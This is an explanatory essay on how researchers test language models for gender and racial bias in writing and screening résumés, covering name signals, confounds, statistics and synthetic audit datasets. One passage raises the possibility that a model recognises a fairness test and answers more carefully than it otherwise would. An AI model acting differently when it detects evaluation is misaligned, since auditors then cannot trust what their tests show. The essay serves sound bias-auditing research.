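One reply is that an open prompt doesn't describe any individual. If a novelist asks for a cardiologist called Katie, no real Katie loses five years of her career. This is a good defence of a single piece of fiction, but it is weaker for résumés, because a request to write one for Maria Garcia may well come from Maria Garcia, and the model often can't tell. Large numbers of invented people may also influence what readers expect of real ones. The Google experiment makes this plausible, although it tested pictures, not résumés.

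### What should a model do when asked to invent someone?

If the user could be the applicant, the model should ask for the missing facts, because answering takes a minute and an invented job could lose the user an offer. Asking doesn't work when a program sends thousands of requests and nobody is there to answer. Researchers' prompts usually rule it out too, because they require a finished résumé. A probe can therefore find a gap between groups in a model that would have asked an ordinary user for the missing facts.

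A model can also leave details blank. GPT-3.5 mostly did so for anonymous applicants, but it filled them in when the prompt contained an ordinary name. Blanks prevent false claims, and a real applicant can easily complete them, but they don't help someone who wants a finished character for a story or a training exercise.

For such a user, the model could vary the details at random, regardless of the name. This satisfies equal treatment, and if the details follow the distribution in the whole population, the invented applicants will also be accurate as a group. Language models are bad at randomizing by themselves. DeepSeek V3.1, for instance, gave every worker in a typical occupation the same gender. It is more reliable to have an ordinary program draw the graduation year, degree and languages, then put them in the prompt.

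Some details about real applicants are related, and random variation breaks those relationships. Yu and colleagues criticise test résumés with inserted demographic cues for doing this, and their own dataset follows base rates, the frequencies found in the real population. They drew gender, race, age, state and education from the Census Bureau's 2023 survey records for workers aged 18 to 44 in five occupations. They estimated years of experience from a long-running household survey, then chose first names to fit each person's gender and age, and surnames to fit their race. They used fixed rules to turn the profiles into 60,800 résumés, so no language model could add its own stereotypes.

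Base rates suit a researcher who can specify which population to imitate. They are a poor default for a chatbot, which would have to guess the population. The right rate for speaking Spanish could be 93 percent if the chatbot assumed that a Hispanic applicant was an immigrant, or 34 percent if it assumed that the applicant was the grandchild of immigrants. Random variation is a better default for fiction because it doesn't make a character's career depend on their name. For a résumé that somebody might send, the model should not invent the career.

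## What besides bias could make the texts differ?

A model may write different résumés for two names because of something other than gender or ethnicity. A name can also suggest a social class, a birth year or a famous person. The difference might appear only with one wording of the prompt, or be a chance result picked out from many comparisons.

### How clearly a name signals a group

A name can only reveal racial bias if the reader associates it with the intended group. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found 89 correspondence audits since 1970 that used names to signal race. Researchers had pretested the names on people in only 17.5 percent of these audits. In another 37.5 percent, they had reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment or another well-known list.

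Gaddis chose 200 first names from New York birth records, which also give the mothers' race and education. Between September 2014 and August 2015, 7,881 people in the United States each read 20 of these names, some with surnames, and wrote down the race or ethnicity they associated with each.

| Version of the name | Black names read as Black | White names read as White |
|---|---|---|
| No surname | 75.0% | 87.3% |
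| Surname typical of the same group | 82.5% | 92.4% |
| White surname on a Black first name, or the reverse | 66.5% | 67.9% |
| First name typical of the least-educated mothers | 91.8% | 64.0% |
| First name typical of the most-educated mothers | 59.5% | 75.7% |

The last two rows combine all the surname versions, including White first names with Hispanic surnames, which respondents seldom read as White.

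Surnames can weaken a test without the researcher noticing. Gaddis describes three audits of applicants with degrees from for-profit colleges, which reached quite different conclusions about race. One used Black surnames with generic or White first names to signal that applicants were Black, and it found no racial discrimination.

A harder problem is that the names people most readily recognise as Black are also those that less-educated mothers tend to choose, so a researcher who picks the clearest names will probably also pick names that suggest a lower social class. Birth records help to separate race from class. In New York, about 92 percent of children called DaQuan have Black mothers, and the figure for Jabari is about the same. But only 12.8 percent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 56.8 percent of those who chose Jabari. If a model writes different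 careers for DaQuan and Jabari, race alone can't explain the difference.

Gaddis surveyed people, and a model may read names differently. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They had eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, assess 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, each in eight versions for different combinations of race and gender. They then showed the models the same files and asked for the applicant's race and gender. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90 percent of the time. Most of the exceptions came from weaker models that refused or gave an answer without a race or gender.

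### Social class

*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys in which 11,530 people judged 1,000 combinations of first names and surnames. On average, respondents thought people with White and Asian names had the most education and income, followed by people with Black names and then Hispanic names. A model that gives Hispanic applicants less senior jobs could be reflecting the same association between names and class.

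According to *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry*, the usual check is to state the suspected trait identically for every group. But stating a degree removes only part of what a name signals about class. When Crabtree and colleagues told respondents in one of their surveys what degree each person had, respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names. The gap shrank considerably when the degree came from an Ivy League university, but it did not disappear.

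Giving every applicant the same background detail in the prompt can remove the effect that a generation probe is meant to measure. If the prompt gives everyone the same degree, for example, the model can no longer give one group less education. It is better to fix a detail that the researcher does not intend to measure, such as that both of the applicant's parents are teachers. If a gap in job seniority remains, it is less likely to come from assumptions about class.

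People may also infer class from names in a survey without acting on it at work. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that the employers in their experiment inferred class from names. Crabtree and colleagues point out that their questions prompted respondents to think about class, whereas a recruiter reading a résumé gets no such prompt.

### Birth year, origin and fame

First names also suggest age. Suppose the women's names in a test typically belong to people three years younger than the men's names do, and half of that difference appears in the model's résumés. The women in the résumés would then be 1.5 years younger than the men, even if gender itself had no effect. That is almost as large as the 1.6-year gap in GPT-4o mini's résumés. The researcher can prevent this by choosing men's and women's names with the same spread of birth years. Stating a date of birth in the prompt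 also works, unless age is the outcome being measured. Birth years are unlikely to explain GPT-4o mini's whole gap, because women were still 1.3 years younger when the prompt supplied no name.

Names within an ethnic group can suggest different countries. In the experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, 11 of the 80 résumés for Asian names mentioned Japanese, four mentioned Vietnamese and two mentioned Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. The names included Kenji Yoshida, Suni Tran and Pheng Chan, with ten résumés each. GPT-3.5 may well have matched languages to particular names, which is different from treating all Asian applicants as foreign. The names also included Harry Wu and Christina Wang. Comparing résumés for names like these with résumés for names like Kenji Yoshida would show how much of the difference depends on a foreign-sounding first name.

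A few names may have affected the résumés because each is associated with a famous person. The list included Jermaine Jackson, which is also a singer's name, and Denzel Gaines, which may be linked to the actor Denzel Washington. The experiment did not show that this happened. There were only four names for Black men, so if Jermaine Jackson's résumés had a year more experience than the other three, the group average would be three months higher than without them. The simplest check is to leave Jermaine Jackson out and recalculate the average. Another is to keep the first name and change the surname, since a model is unlikely to associate Jermaine Mosby with the singer.

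Lakisha Washington and Jamal Jones, names from the 2004 audit, appear in academic writing about discrimination, and models learn from such writing. A test that reuses them could measure how a model responds to familiar research examples, so at least some of the names should be new.

A model also learns less about rare names than common ones, so it may write more generic careers for them, whatever the group. To test this, a researcher can match the groups on how often their names occur in a large collection of text and on how many tokens each name has. Comparing common and rare names within one group would show the effect of frequency alone.

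### Can a test change race and nothing else?

These checks treat class and origin as confounders, which Crabtree and colleagues say is only one of two defensible views. If people discriminate against Black applicants partly because they assume these applicants are poor, class is part of how racial discrimination works, and removing its effect would hide some of what the researcher wants to measure.

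Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose that researchers treat race as a bundle of separate elements. An article quoted by Wasow (2015), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*, lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status as examples. Researchers can't randomly assign a person's race, but they can measure the effect of exposure to a racial cue, or compare people within one group who differ in one changeable element. On this view, a test with names uses the first design. Comparing DaQuan with Jabari comes close to the second, because it varies class within one racial group.

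*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) rejects the idea that any experiment can isolate race. It treats race as a product of history and institutions, such as slavery and segregation, rather than a biological trait. If so, a racial cue changes what the other facts in a file mean. An employer who reads that two applicants have high school diplomas may assume that the Black applicant went to a worse school, because segregation and neglect did make many schools worse. The employer then sees two applicants who differ in more than race, even though the rest of their files match.

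Kohler-Hausmann raises a similar objection to the bundle of sticks. The elements may get their meaning from one another, whereas the metaphor implies that each would have the same effect if the others changed. Speaking Spanish, for example, might count differently on a résumé if the reader takes the applicant to be White. Kohler-Hausmann still considers audits valuable, and argues that they reveal discrimination because we judge that applicants who present themselves in the same way ought to get the same response, a judgement that requires knowledge of history and a view of what is fair.

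Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, replies that an audit can show discrimination by changing a signal of race and comparing the responses, without changing anyone's race. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination is asking whether the employer would have treated the same application differently with another signal on it. She isn't asking whether she would have got the job if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race, since she might then never have applied. Weinberger accepts that causal analysis alone can't settle whether a name counts as a signal of race, which also depends on facts about society and on what we mean by discrimination.

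Another common approach defines the effect of race as the effect of *perceived* race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in research on causation and note that researchers commonly equate this effect with discrimination. The dispute matters because courts may rely on such studies. It also matters for software because, as *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes, some formal definitions of algorithmic fairness use the same kind of causal model.

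Weinberger's reply is enough to support a modest claim about language models. If GPT-3.5 writes Kenji Yoshida a different career from Paul Bennett, the name caused the difference, and we can say so without defining what it would mean for an invented person to change race. To claim that *Asian* names cause the difference, researchers need to test more names and check for effects of class, origin and fame. Kohler-Hausmann's point about diplomas applies most clearly to fixed-facts prompts, where the model may interpret the same qualification differently depending on the name. An open prompt has no qualifications to hold constant, but researchers still have to explain why a particular difference would be wrong.

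### The wording and form of the request

A phrase that appears in every prompt can strengthen the effect of a name, even though it cannot create a difference between groups by itself. Armstrong and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that each person was "applying for a position in the United States". People rarely mention the country when an American applies for a job at home, so the phrase might suggest an applicant from abroad, especially alongside a name like Mei Lin. Running the same names with "applying for a job in Chicago" would show whether the signs of immigration depend on the original wording.

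Gaebler and colleagues tested the effect of wording more systematically. They had GPT-4 produce four rewordings of their prompt by translating it into a foreign language and back. They also left out the interview transcripts, told the model to follow American anti-discrimination guidelines, and replaced the racially diverse Texas school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. GPT-3.5 rated women and minority applicants moderately higher under all these conditions, and the size of the gaps changed only modestly, so an accident of wording probably doesn't explain this result. Wording may still matter in other cases, since other models have given quite different results when researchers asked them to rank applicants instead of rating them.

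Stating an applicant's race or region of origin instead of implying it with a name removes most of the clues about class and fame, but it can produce a different result. Ul Haq and colleagues tried both with JEV, the decision model in their November 2026 test. Asian names lowered scores by 0.11 points out of 100 compared with White names, while stating that the applicant was Asian made almost no difference. They conclude that names drive the model's remaining bias, but the statement had the larger effect for region of origin. Stating that an applicant came from Africa raised the score by 0.37 points compared with North America, while African names raised it by 0.11. Neither kind of cue is consistently stronger, so a result that appears with both is more convincing than one that appears with only one.

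Adding a line to a CV may affect the result, whatever the line says. Laya, the other decision model in that test, always gave an unchanged CV the same score. But a CV fell by an average of 1.26 places in the ranking when the researchers added "Gender: Male", and by 1.15 when they added "Gender: Female". Comparing only the women's version with the original would suggest discrimination against women, although men did slightly worse. Researchers should compare the groups with each other, and could also add a meaningless line, such as a file number, to measure the effect of the edit itself.

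The effect of language is difficult to separate from that of the labour market. Armstrong and colleagues compare their results with those of Lippens, who questioned GPT in Dutch about jobs in a Dutch-speaking labour market. Lippens found a preference for Dutch names and effects that depended on the combination of gender and ethnicity. Armstrong and colleagues, who asked in English about interviews for American jobs, found no such combined effects. The language, country and names all differed, so any of them could explain the different results. A cleaner test would use the same names and vacancies in four versions, pairing each language with each country.

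Researchers can also vary the temperature to see whether a gap persists, but Ul Haq and colleagues report that OpenAI's models accept only the default temperature when they reason before answering.

Model updates can distort comparisons both within a study and between studies. If a researcher collects the men's résumés first and the women's a week later, an update in between could create a gap. Sending the requests in random order prevents this. Readers may also compare results from different versions that share a product name. Armstrong and colleagues used the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, whose few significant racial gaps in scores favoured White names. Gaebler and colleagues used the January 2024 version, which favoured minority applicants. The tasks differed too, so only a test of both versions on the same files could show whether the update changed the bias.

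### Many features, one striking result

Researchers who code a résumé for everything from its degrees to its gaps give chance many opportunities. Suppose a name has no effect at all, and a researcher compares 20 independent features at the 5 percent level. Each comparison has a 95 percent chance of correctly showing nothing, so

P(at least one false finding) = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The researcher has a 64 percent chance of at least one false finding and a 26 percent chance of two or more. A paper that reports only the significant features will therefore often describe a bias that doesn't exist.

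The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false finding back to about 5 percent. The gap in work experience that Armstrong and colleagues found between White women and White men had a p-value of 0.022. As one of 20 comparisons, it would be far above that threshold. It would pass the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method only if at least nine of the 20 comparisons passed. The differences in languages and foreign experience have p-values below 0.001, so they would remain significant under either correction, although the tests behind those p-values don't account for the small number of names.

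Real features are seldom independent. An applicant with an earlier graduation date usually has more experience and a more senior job. The probability of a false finding is therefore somewhat below 64 percent, but when one does occur, several related features may support it. They can look like separate confirmations when they all reflect the same chance difference.

Statistical corrections for multiple comparisons don't work if nobody counted the comparisons. Anyone who reads 320 résumés will notice something odd, such as the one that listed a green card. Researchers who then decide to study green cards have chosen their question because of a pattern they had already seen. Language models make this easy to fix because new résumés cost very little to generate. Researchers can explore one set, write down the few features worth testing, and then test them on a newly generated set, preferably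 with new names.

### Why a biased model can pass

The opposite mistake is to treat a test that finds no significant difference as proof of fairness. With only a few names per group, variation between names can hide even a large gap. Names that the model misreads also weaken the result. If the model reacts only to the group it associates with a name, then

measured gap = true gap × (share of Black names read as Black − share of White names read as Black)

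Suppose the true gap is 10 months and the model never mistakes a White name for a Black one. If it recognised Black names as often as Gaddis's respondents did, the measured gap would be 9.2 months with names typically given by the least-educated mothers and 6.0 months with names typically given by the most-educated. With a standard error of 3.5 months, only the 9.2-month gap would be statistically significant. Asking the model which group each name suggests would reveal the problem.

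Crude measurements can miss a difference too. In *Bias in the Tails*, the length and tone of the summaries hardly changed with the name. The researchers also measured how many words two summaries shared:

overlap = number of different words in both summaries / number of different words in either

In all four models, summaries under different names overlapped slightly less than repeated summaries under the same name. The difference was larger in the later sentences, including the one that assessed the applicant. Counting only positive and negative words would have shown almost no difference. Planting a known difference in some of the texts would reveal whether a measure misses differences of this kind.

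Noise can also hide a gap, and may have done so in GPT-6 Luna's unstable scores. To show that a model is acceptably fair, a researcher should decide in advance how large a gap would matter and check that the whole 95 percent confidence interval lies within that limit. When Ul Haq and colleagues stated that the applicant was a woman instead of a man, GPT-6 Luna's scores rose by 0.33 points, with an interval of roughly −0.15 to +0.81 based on the variation between runs. If the limit were half a point, this result would not show that the model is acceptably fair, because the interval extends beyond it.

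A model might also recognise that somebody is testing it for bias and answer more carefully. A line such as "Gender: Female" at the top of a résumé is unusual in real applications but common in fairness tests. Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps when they added realistic details about an employer, which fits this explanation, but the details themselves could also have changed the decisions. A better check would keep the details the same and vary only how much the request looks like a test, for example by putting the gender in an ordinary sentence of a cover letter. Generation probes may be harder to recognise, because each session contains only an ordinary request for one person's résumé.

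## Can model-written applicants be trusted as test material for other systems?

An auditor can rely on model-written applicants only if the writing model changed nothing except the demographic cue. That is hard to guarantee, because models of the same kind gave women shorter careers than men when researchers let them invent résumés.

### Why auditors let models write the files

One reason to use model-written applicants is speed. In a traditional audit, people write the matched résumés by hand, which is too slow for a company that regularly retrains its ranking system. The pipeline that Yashwant and colleagues describe can produce six candidates, each in ten versions, with seven requests to the writing model. Translation and checking take two more requests per résumé.

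Privacy is another reason to use synthetic CVs. Real CVs contain personal data and seldom state the applicant's religion, ethnicity or disability. Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo (2025) point out in *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* that the European Union's AI Act recommends synthetic data as a primary option for detecting bias without processing personal data.

Writing new résumés also gives the auditor more control. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, wanted pairs of résumés in which one applicant was clearly better qualified, but real résumés seldom come with a correct answer about who is better. Another drawback of public collections is that a model may already have seen them in training.

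### How the writer's bias can pass for the system's

In the Boston and Chicago audit, the researchers had the résumés before they assigned the names at random, so the text could not depend on the name. A model that writes a résumé for a particular group offers no such protection:

measured gap = effect of the cue + effect of unintended changes in the text

Suppose a ranking system ignores gender. An auditor asks a model to rewrite a neutral résumé as a woman's, but the model also changes "led a team" to "supported a team", and the score falls by 2 points. The auditor would report a bias against women, although the system responded only to the weaker experience. If the system instead gave women 2 extra points, the two effects would cancel and the system would appear fair.

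Fixing the facts doesn't remove this risk. The German résumés of Leininger and colleagues still contained traces of gender. If a ranking system scored those résumés differently, an auditor could not tell whether it had reacted to the names or to words such as "Fachkraft".

### The ManpowerGroup pipeline

Yashwant and colleagues try to solve this problem by having a model write neutral résumés first, then telling it to add demographic signals without changing the qualifications. Some of the applicants suit the job and some clearly don't. The unsuitable ones help detect a system that raises every score for one group. Such a system would promote unqualified people in that group without demoting its qualified members.

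Another language model then condenses every résumé into English fields such as role, skills and education. Finally, an embedding model, which represents a text as a list of numbers, processes the résumé and the job description. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

score = (r · j) / (|r| × |j|)

Here r is the résumé and j is the job. The score is close to 1 when the embedding model represents the two texts in nearly the same way.

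In the example published in August 2026, a fine-tuned version of the open model EmbeddingGemma ranked 100 base candidates for each of five jobs. Each candidate had a neutral version and nine demographic variants. The shortlist had ten places, and the measures of ranking quality used the top 15.

| Metric | What it measures | Needed to pass | Range across the nine variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score change | Average change from the neutral version | At most 0.02 either way | +0.0013 to +0.0074 |
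| Rank change | Average number of places moved, divided by 10 | At most 0.50 | 0.430 to 0.533 |
| Flip rate | Share of candidates who enter or leave the top 10 | At most 5% | 1.6% to 3.2% |
| Retention | Share of the neutral top 10 who stay in it | At least 0.80 | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| Impact ratio | Retention divided by the neutral version's retention | At least 0.80 | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| Recall | Share of suitable candidates who reach the top 15 | At least 0.80 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
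| nDCG | How near the top the suitable candidates come | At least 0.80 | 0.780 to 0.844 |
| Equal opportunity | Change in the share of suitable candidates in the top 15 | At most 0.10 | 0 to 0.04 |
| Equalised odds | The larger of that change and the same change for unsuitable candidates | At most 0.10 | 0 to 0.04 |

Including the neutral version, this gave 90 results: 86 passes, four borderline findings and no failures. The automatic report labelled the system "low risk".

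One borderline finding concerned the variant for older French women with a disability, who moved 5.33 places on average, although their average score rose slightly. The other three concerned nDCG, which gives a suitable candidate in position k a weight of 1/log₂(k + 1), adds up the weights and divides by the best possible total. The neutral version itself scored only 0.786. It has no demographic changes, so its score can only reflect how well the system ranks candidates in general, as Yashwant and colleagues acknowledge. One of the two flagged variants scored 0.793, which is better than the neutral version.

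The 86 passes are less reassuring than they sound. Seven come from comparing the neutral version with itself. Flip rate, retention and impact ratio also repeat the same information. With 100 candidates and ten places, everyone who drops out makes room for someone else, so

flip rate = 0.2 × (1 − retention)

The impact ratio equals retention because the neutral version always retains all of its own top 10.

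A more serious weakness is that the pipeline ranks each variant separately, so older women with a disability compete only with one another. If the system took 0.1 off all their scores, their order would stay the same, and only one of the nine metrics, the score change, would reveal the penalty. The pipeline also selects ten of the 100 applicants in every variant, so the selection rates are always equal and applying the four-fifths rule to them could never reveal adverse impact.

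Yashwant and colleagues describe adding one demographic change at a time, but each of their nine variants changes two to four of five traits: gender and origin, age, distance from work, languages, and disability. The neutral version also counts as a young French man who lives nearby and speaks only French. If the traits never interacted, nine comparisons would be just enough to calculate the separate effects, but none would be left to check that assumption.

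The example also lacks a rewritten résumé with no demographic signal. Candidates moved more than four places on average in every variant, and every variant's average score rose slightly. Rewriting alone might have caused both changes. The researchers propose detecting unintended changes in qualifications by comparing each variant's score with the neutral version's, but the system under test calculates both scores. A lower score could therefore result from either the writer weakening the résumé or the system penalising the group.

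Six of the seven authors work for ManpowerGroup, which has a commercial interest in cheap audits that satisfy regulators. They have not published the code, prompts or résumés, but outsiders can request access, subject to the company's review. They present the results as a worked example from a single run and warn against relying on such results for legal purposes without repeated trials. They used a fixed rule rather than a recruiter's judgment to determine which candidates counted as suitable.

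### When the judge also wrote the résumés

A language model that ranks applicants may also favor text it wrote itself. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used. They had several models write a new summary for each résumé and left the rest unchanged. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one.

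After the researchers controlled for writing quality, the five larger models showed a self-preference of 67 to 82 percent, measured as the probability of choosing the model's own summary minus the probability of choosing the human-written one. GPT-4o, at 82 percent, chose its own summary about 91 percent of the time. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when human raters thought the human-written one was better.

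The researchers also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool had five candidates with two résumés each, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary written by the judge. The judge picked four of the ten résumés. On average across those three models, résumés with the judge's own summary were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. If the 60 percent is a ratio, about 2.5 of the four places went to résumés with the judge's own summaries. But the paper also uses "more likely" for differences in percentage points, and if that is the meaning here, those résumés took an even larger share.

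If one model wrote every file in an audit, self-preference might raise all the scores equally and leave the gap between groups unchanged. The risk is greater when the baseline is a person's own résumé and a model has edited only the demographic variants. The judge could then score the variants higher because of the editing, and the result would look like a preference for whichever group the edit signalled.

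Yashwant and colleagues recommend using different model families to write text and to judge it. This removes the most direct form of self-preference, but a judge may still favour another model's style. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 39 percentage points. When Xu and colleagues used human ratings to account for quality, they found no significant self-preference between models, so some of these choices may reflect better writing. Changing the judge also doesn't correct a writing model that weakens women's résumés, and models from different companies may have learned similar stereotypes from similar text.

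Telling the judge to ignore whether a person or a model wrote the text reduced GPT-4o's preference for model-written summaries over human ones from 82 to 61 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79 to 30 percent. Adding two small Llama models and taking a majority vote brought the figures down to 30 and 23 percent. But this gives two of the three votes to models with only 1 and 3 billion parameters, which may be poor judges of candidates.

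### Testing whether the screener can recognise a better candidate

A program that chose applicants at random would show no gender gap, so it could pass a bias audit and still be useless. Castleman and colleagues therefore test accuracy as well as bias. They collected 186 job advertisements and had models write a résumé that met each job's requirements. The models then made a better version by adding one to three preferred qualifications, or a worse one by removing one to three required qualifications. The better candidate has every qualification the other has and at least one more, so the correct choice is clear.

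Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a set of files. The table shows how often some of the nine screeners chose the better candidate in the results published in February 2026.

| Screener | One qualification apart, Claude's files | One apart, Gemini's files | Three apart, Claude's files | Three apart, Gemini's files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 90% | 98% | 99% |
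| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 59% | 86% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 50% | 76% | 88% |

Claude did no better on its own files than on Gemini's, so self-preference does not explain the pattern. Every screener did at least as well on Gemini's files as on Claude's, which suggests that Gemini made the differences between candidates easier to see. When the candidates differed by two qualifications, GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 90 percent on Gemini's files and 74 percent on Claude's, and an auditor who used only one model to write the files would have seen only one of these figures.

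For the bias test, the researchers copied a résumé, reworded the copy and only then added names or awards that signalled race and gender. This order prevented the writer from adapting the wording to the group. The screening models could decline to choose, which is the correct answer for equally qualified candidates, but most did so less than 90 percent of the time. When they had to choose, several favoured women and Black candidates, while GPT-5 showed negligible differences.

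The researchers read 80 of the generated pairs and removed four with minor errors. They also tried real résumés from a Reddit forum, on which average accuracy fell by 9 percentage points. The screening models still ranked in much the same order, so the generated pairs were more useful for comparing them than for predicting how often one would be right in practice.

### Test files with less invention

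An auditor can also use real career data so that the model has less to invent. The résumés in *Bias in the Tails* take their job histories from OpenResume, a collection based on anonymised real careers. Saldivar and colleagues recombined parts of real CVs. People in Europe donated 1,211 CVs between June 2023 and May 2024, along with details such as age, gender and religion. A program used 948 of them to assemble 2,218 new CVs, and a research assistant kept the 1,730 with the most coherent careers. Crowd workers asked to tell real CVs from synthetic ones were right 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

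To protect the donors, the program used a combination of traits only if at least 20 real CVs matched it. As a result, each synthetic CV represents only one demographic trait, and none represents a disabled person or a Muslim. The CVs have no names and do not come in matched pairs. If a system scores women's CVs lower, the reason may be a difference between the careers of the men and women who donated.

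PopResume, the collection by Yu and colleagues, also preserves real differences between groups, but comes with a method for separating their effects:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through names and addresses

The researchers tested text and image models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected trait. In six, the direct effect and the combined effect of the other two paths roughly cancelled, so an audit of average scores would not have detected either.

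PopResume avoids a writing model's bias by using fixed rules, but those rules assign first names without regard to race. A Black applicant is therefore no more likely than a White one to have a distinctively Black first name, so PopResume may miss discrimination based on such names.

*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of fictional profiles that a language model wrote using real data as a guide. The researchers work for Malt, an online marketplace for freelancers. They grouped job titles from 660,000 real profiles into 134 occupations and identified the skills typical of each. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote 4,019 fictional profiles in five languages. For 669 of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash made a twin that differed only in gendered language, such as "consultante expérimentée" for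 "consultant expérimenté". One researcher checked every twin.

Both twins compete against the same unchanged profiles, which avoids the ManpowerGroup pipeline's problem of ranking each group separately. The November 2026 paper tested eleven embedding models. In English and Dutch, the twins' positions differed by less than one place on average. In French, E5 (base) ranked the twins an average of 525 places apart for detailed project descriptions and strongly favoured the masculine version, although most of these gaps occurred far below the top results. Arctic Embed v2 ranked them 114 places apart, with almost no overall preference for either gender.

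The English result is weak evidence of fairness, because English twins differ by only a few pronouns and contain no names. The French result could reflect how a model handles grammar rather than what it associates with women, but a freelancer who drops out of the top results loses work either way.

The profiles are also more uniform than real ones. They use about 22,000 different words, while a real sample of the same size uses 33,000. Another Gemini model judged how well each profile suited each project. On 80 pairs, it agreed with three members of the research team about as well as they agreed with one another. Eighty pairs is a small check on 1.6 million judgements, especially since models from the same family wrote the profiles.

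### A checklist for a sound test set

- Finish the qualifications before adding a demographic cue, and let an ordinary program insert the cue where possible.
- Change one trait at a time, using many names or phrases for each group.
- Include exact copies and rewrites without a cue, to measure how much scores change anyway.
- Ask people who cannot see the cue whether the qualifications still match.
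- Include pairs with a clearly better candidate, and unsuitable candidates as well as suitable ones.
- Use at least two writing models from families other than the judge's, and report their results separately.
- Rank the groups in the same pool, as an employer would.
- Repeat part of the test with real résumés, and publish the files so that others can check them.
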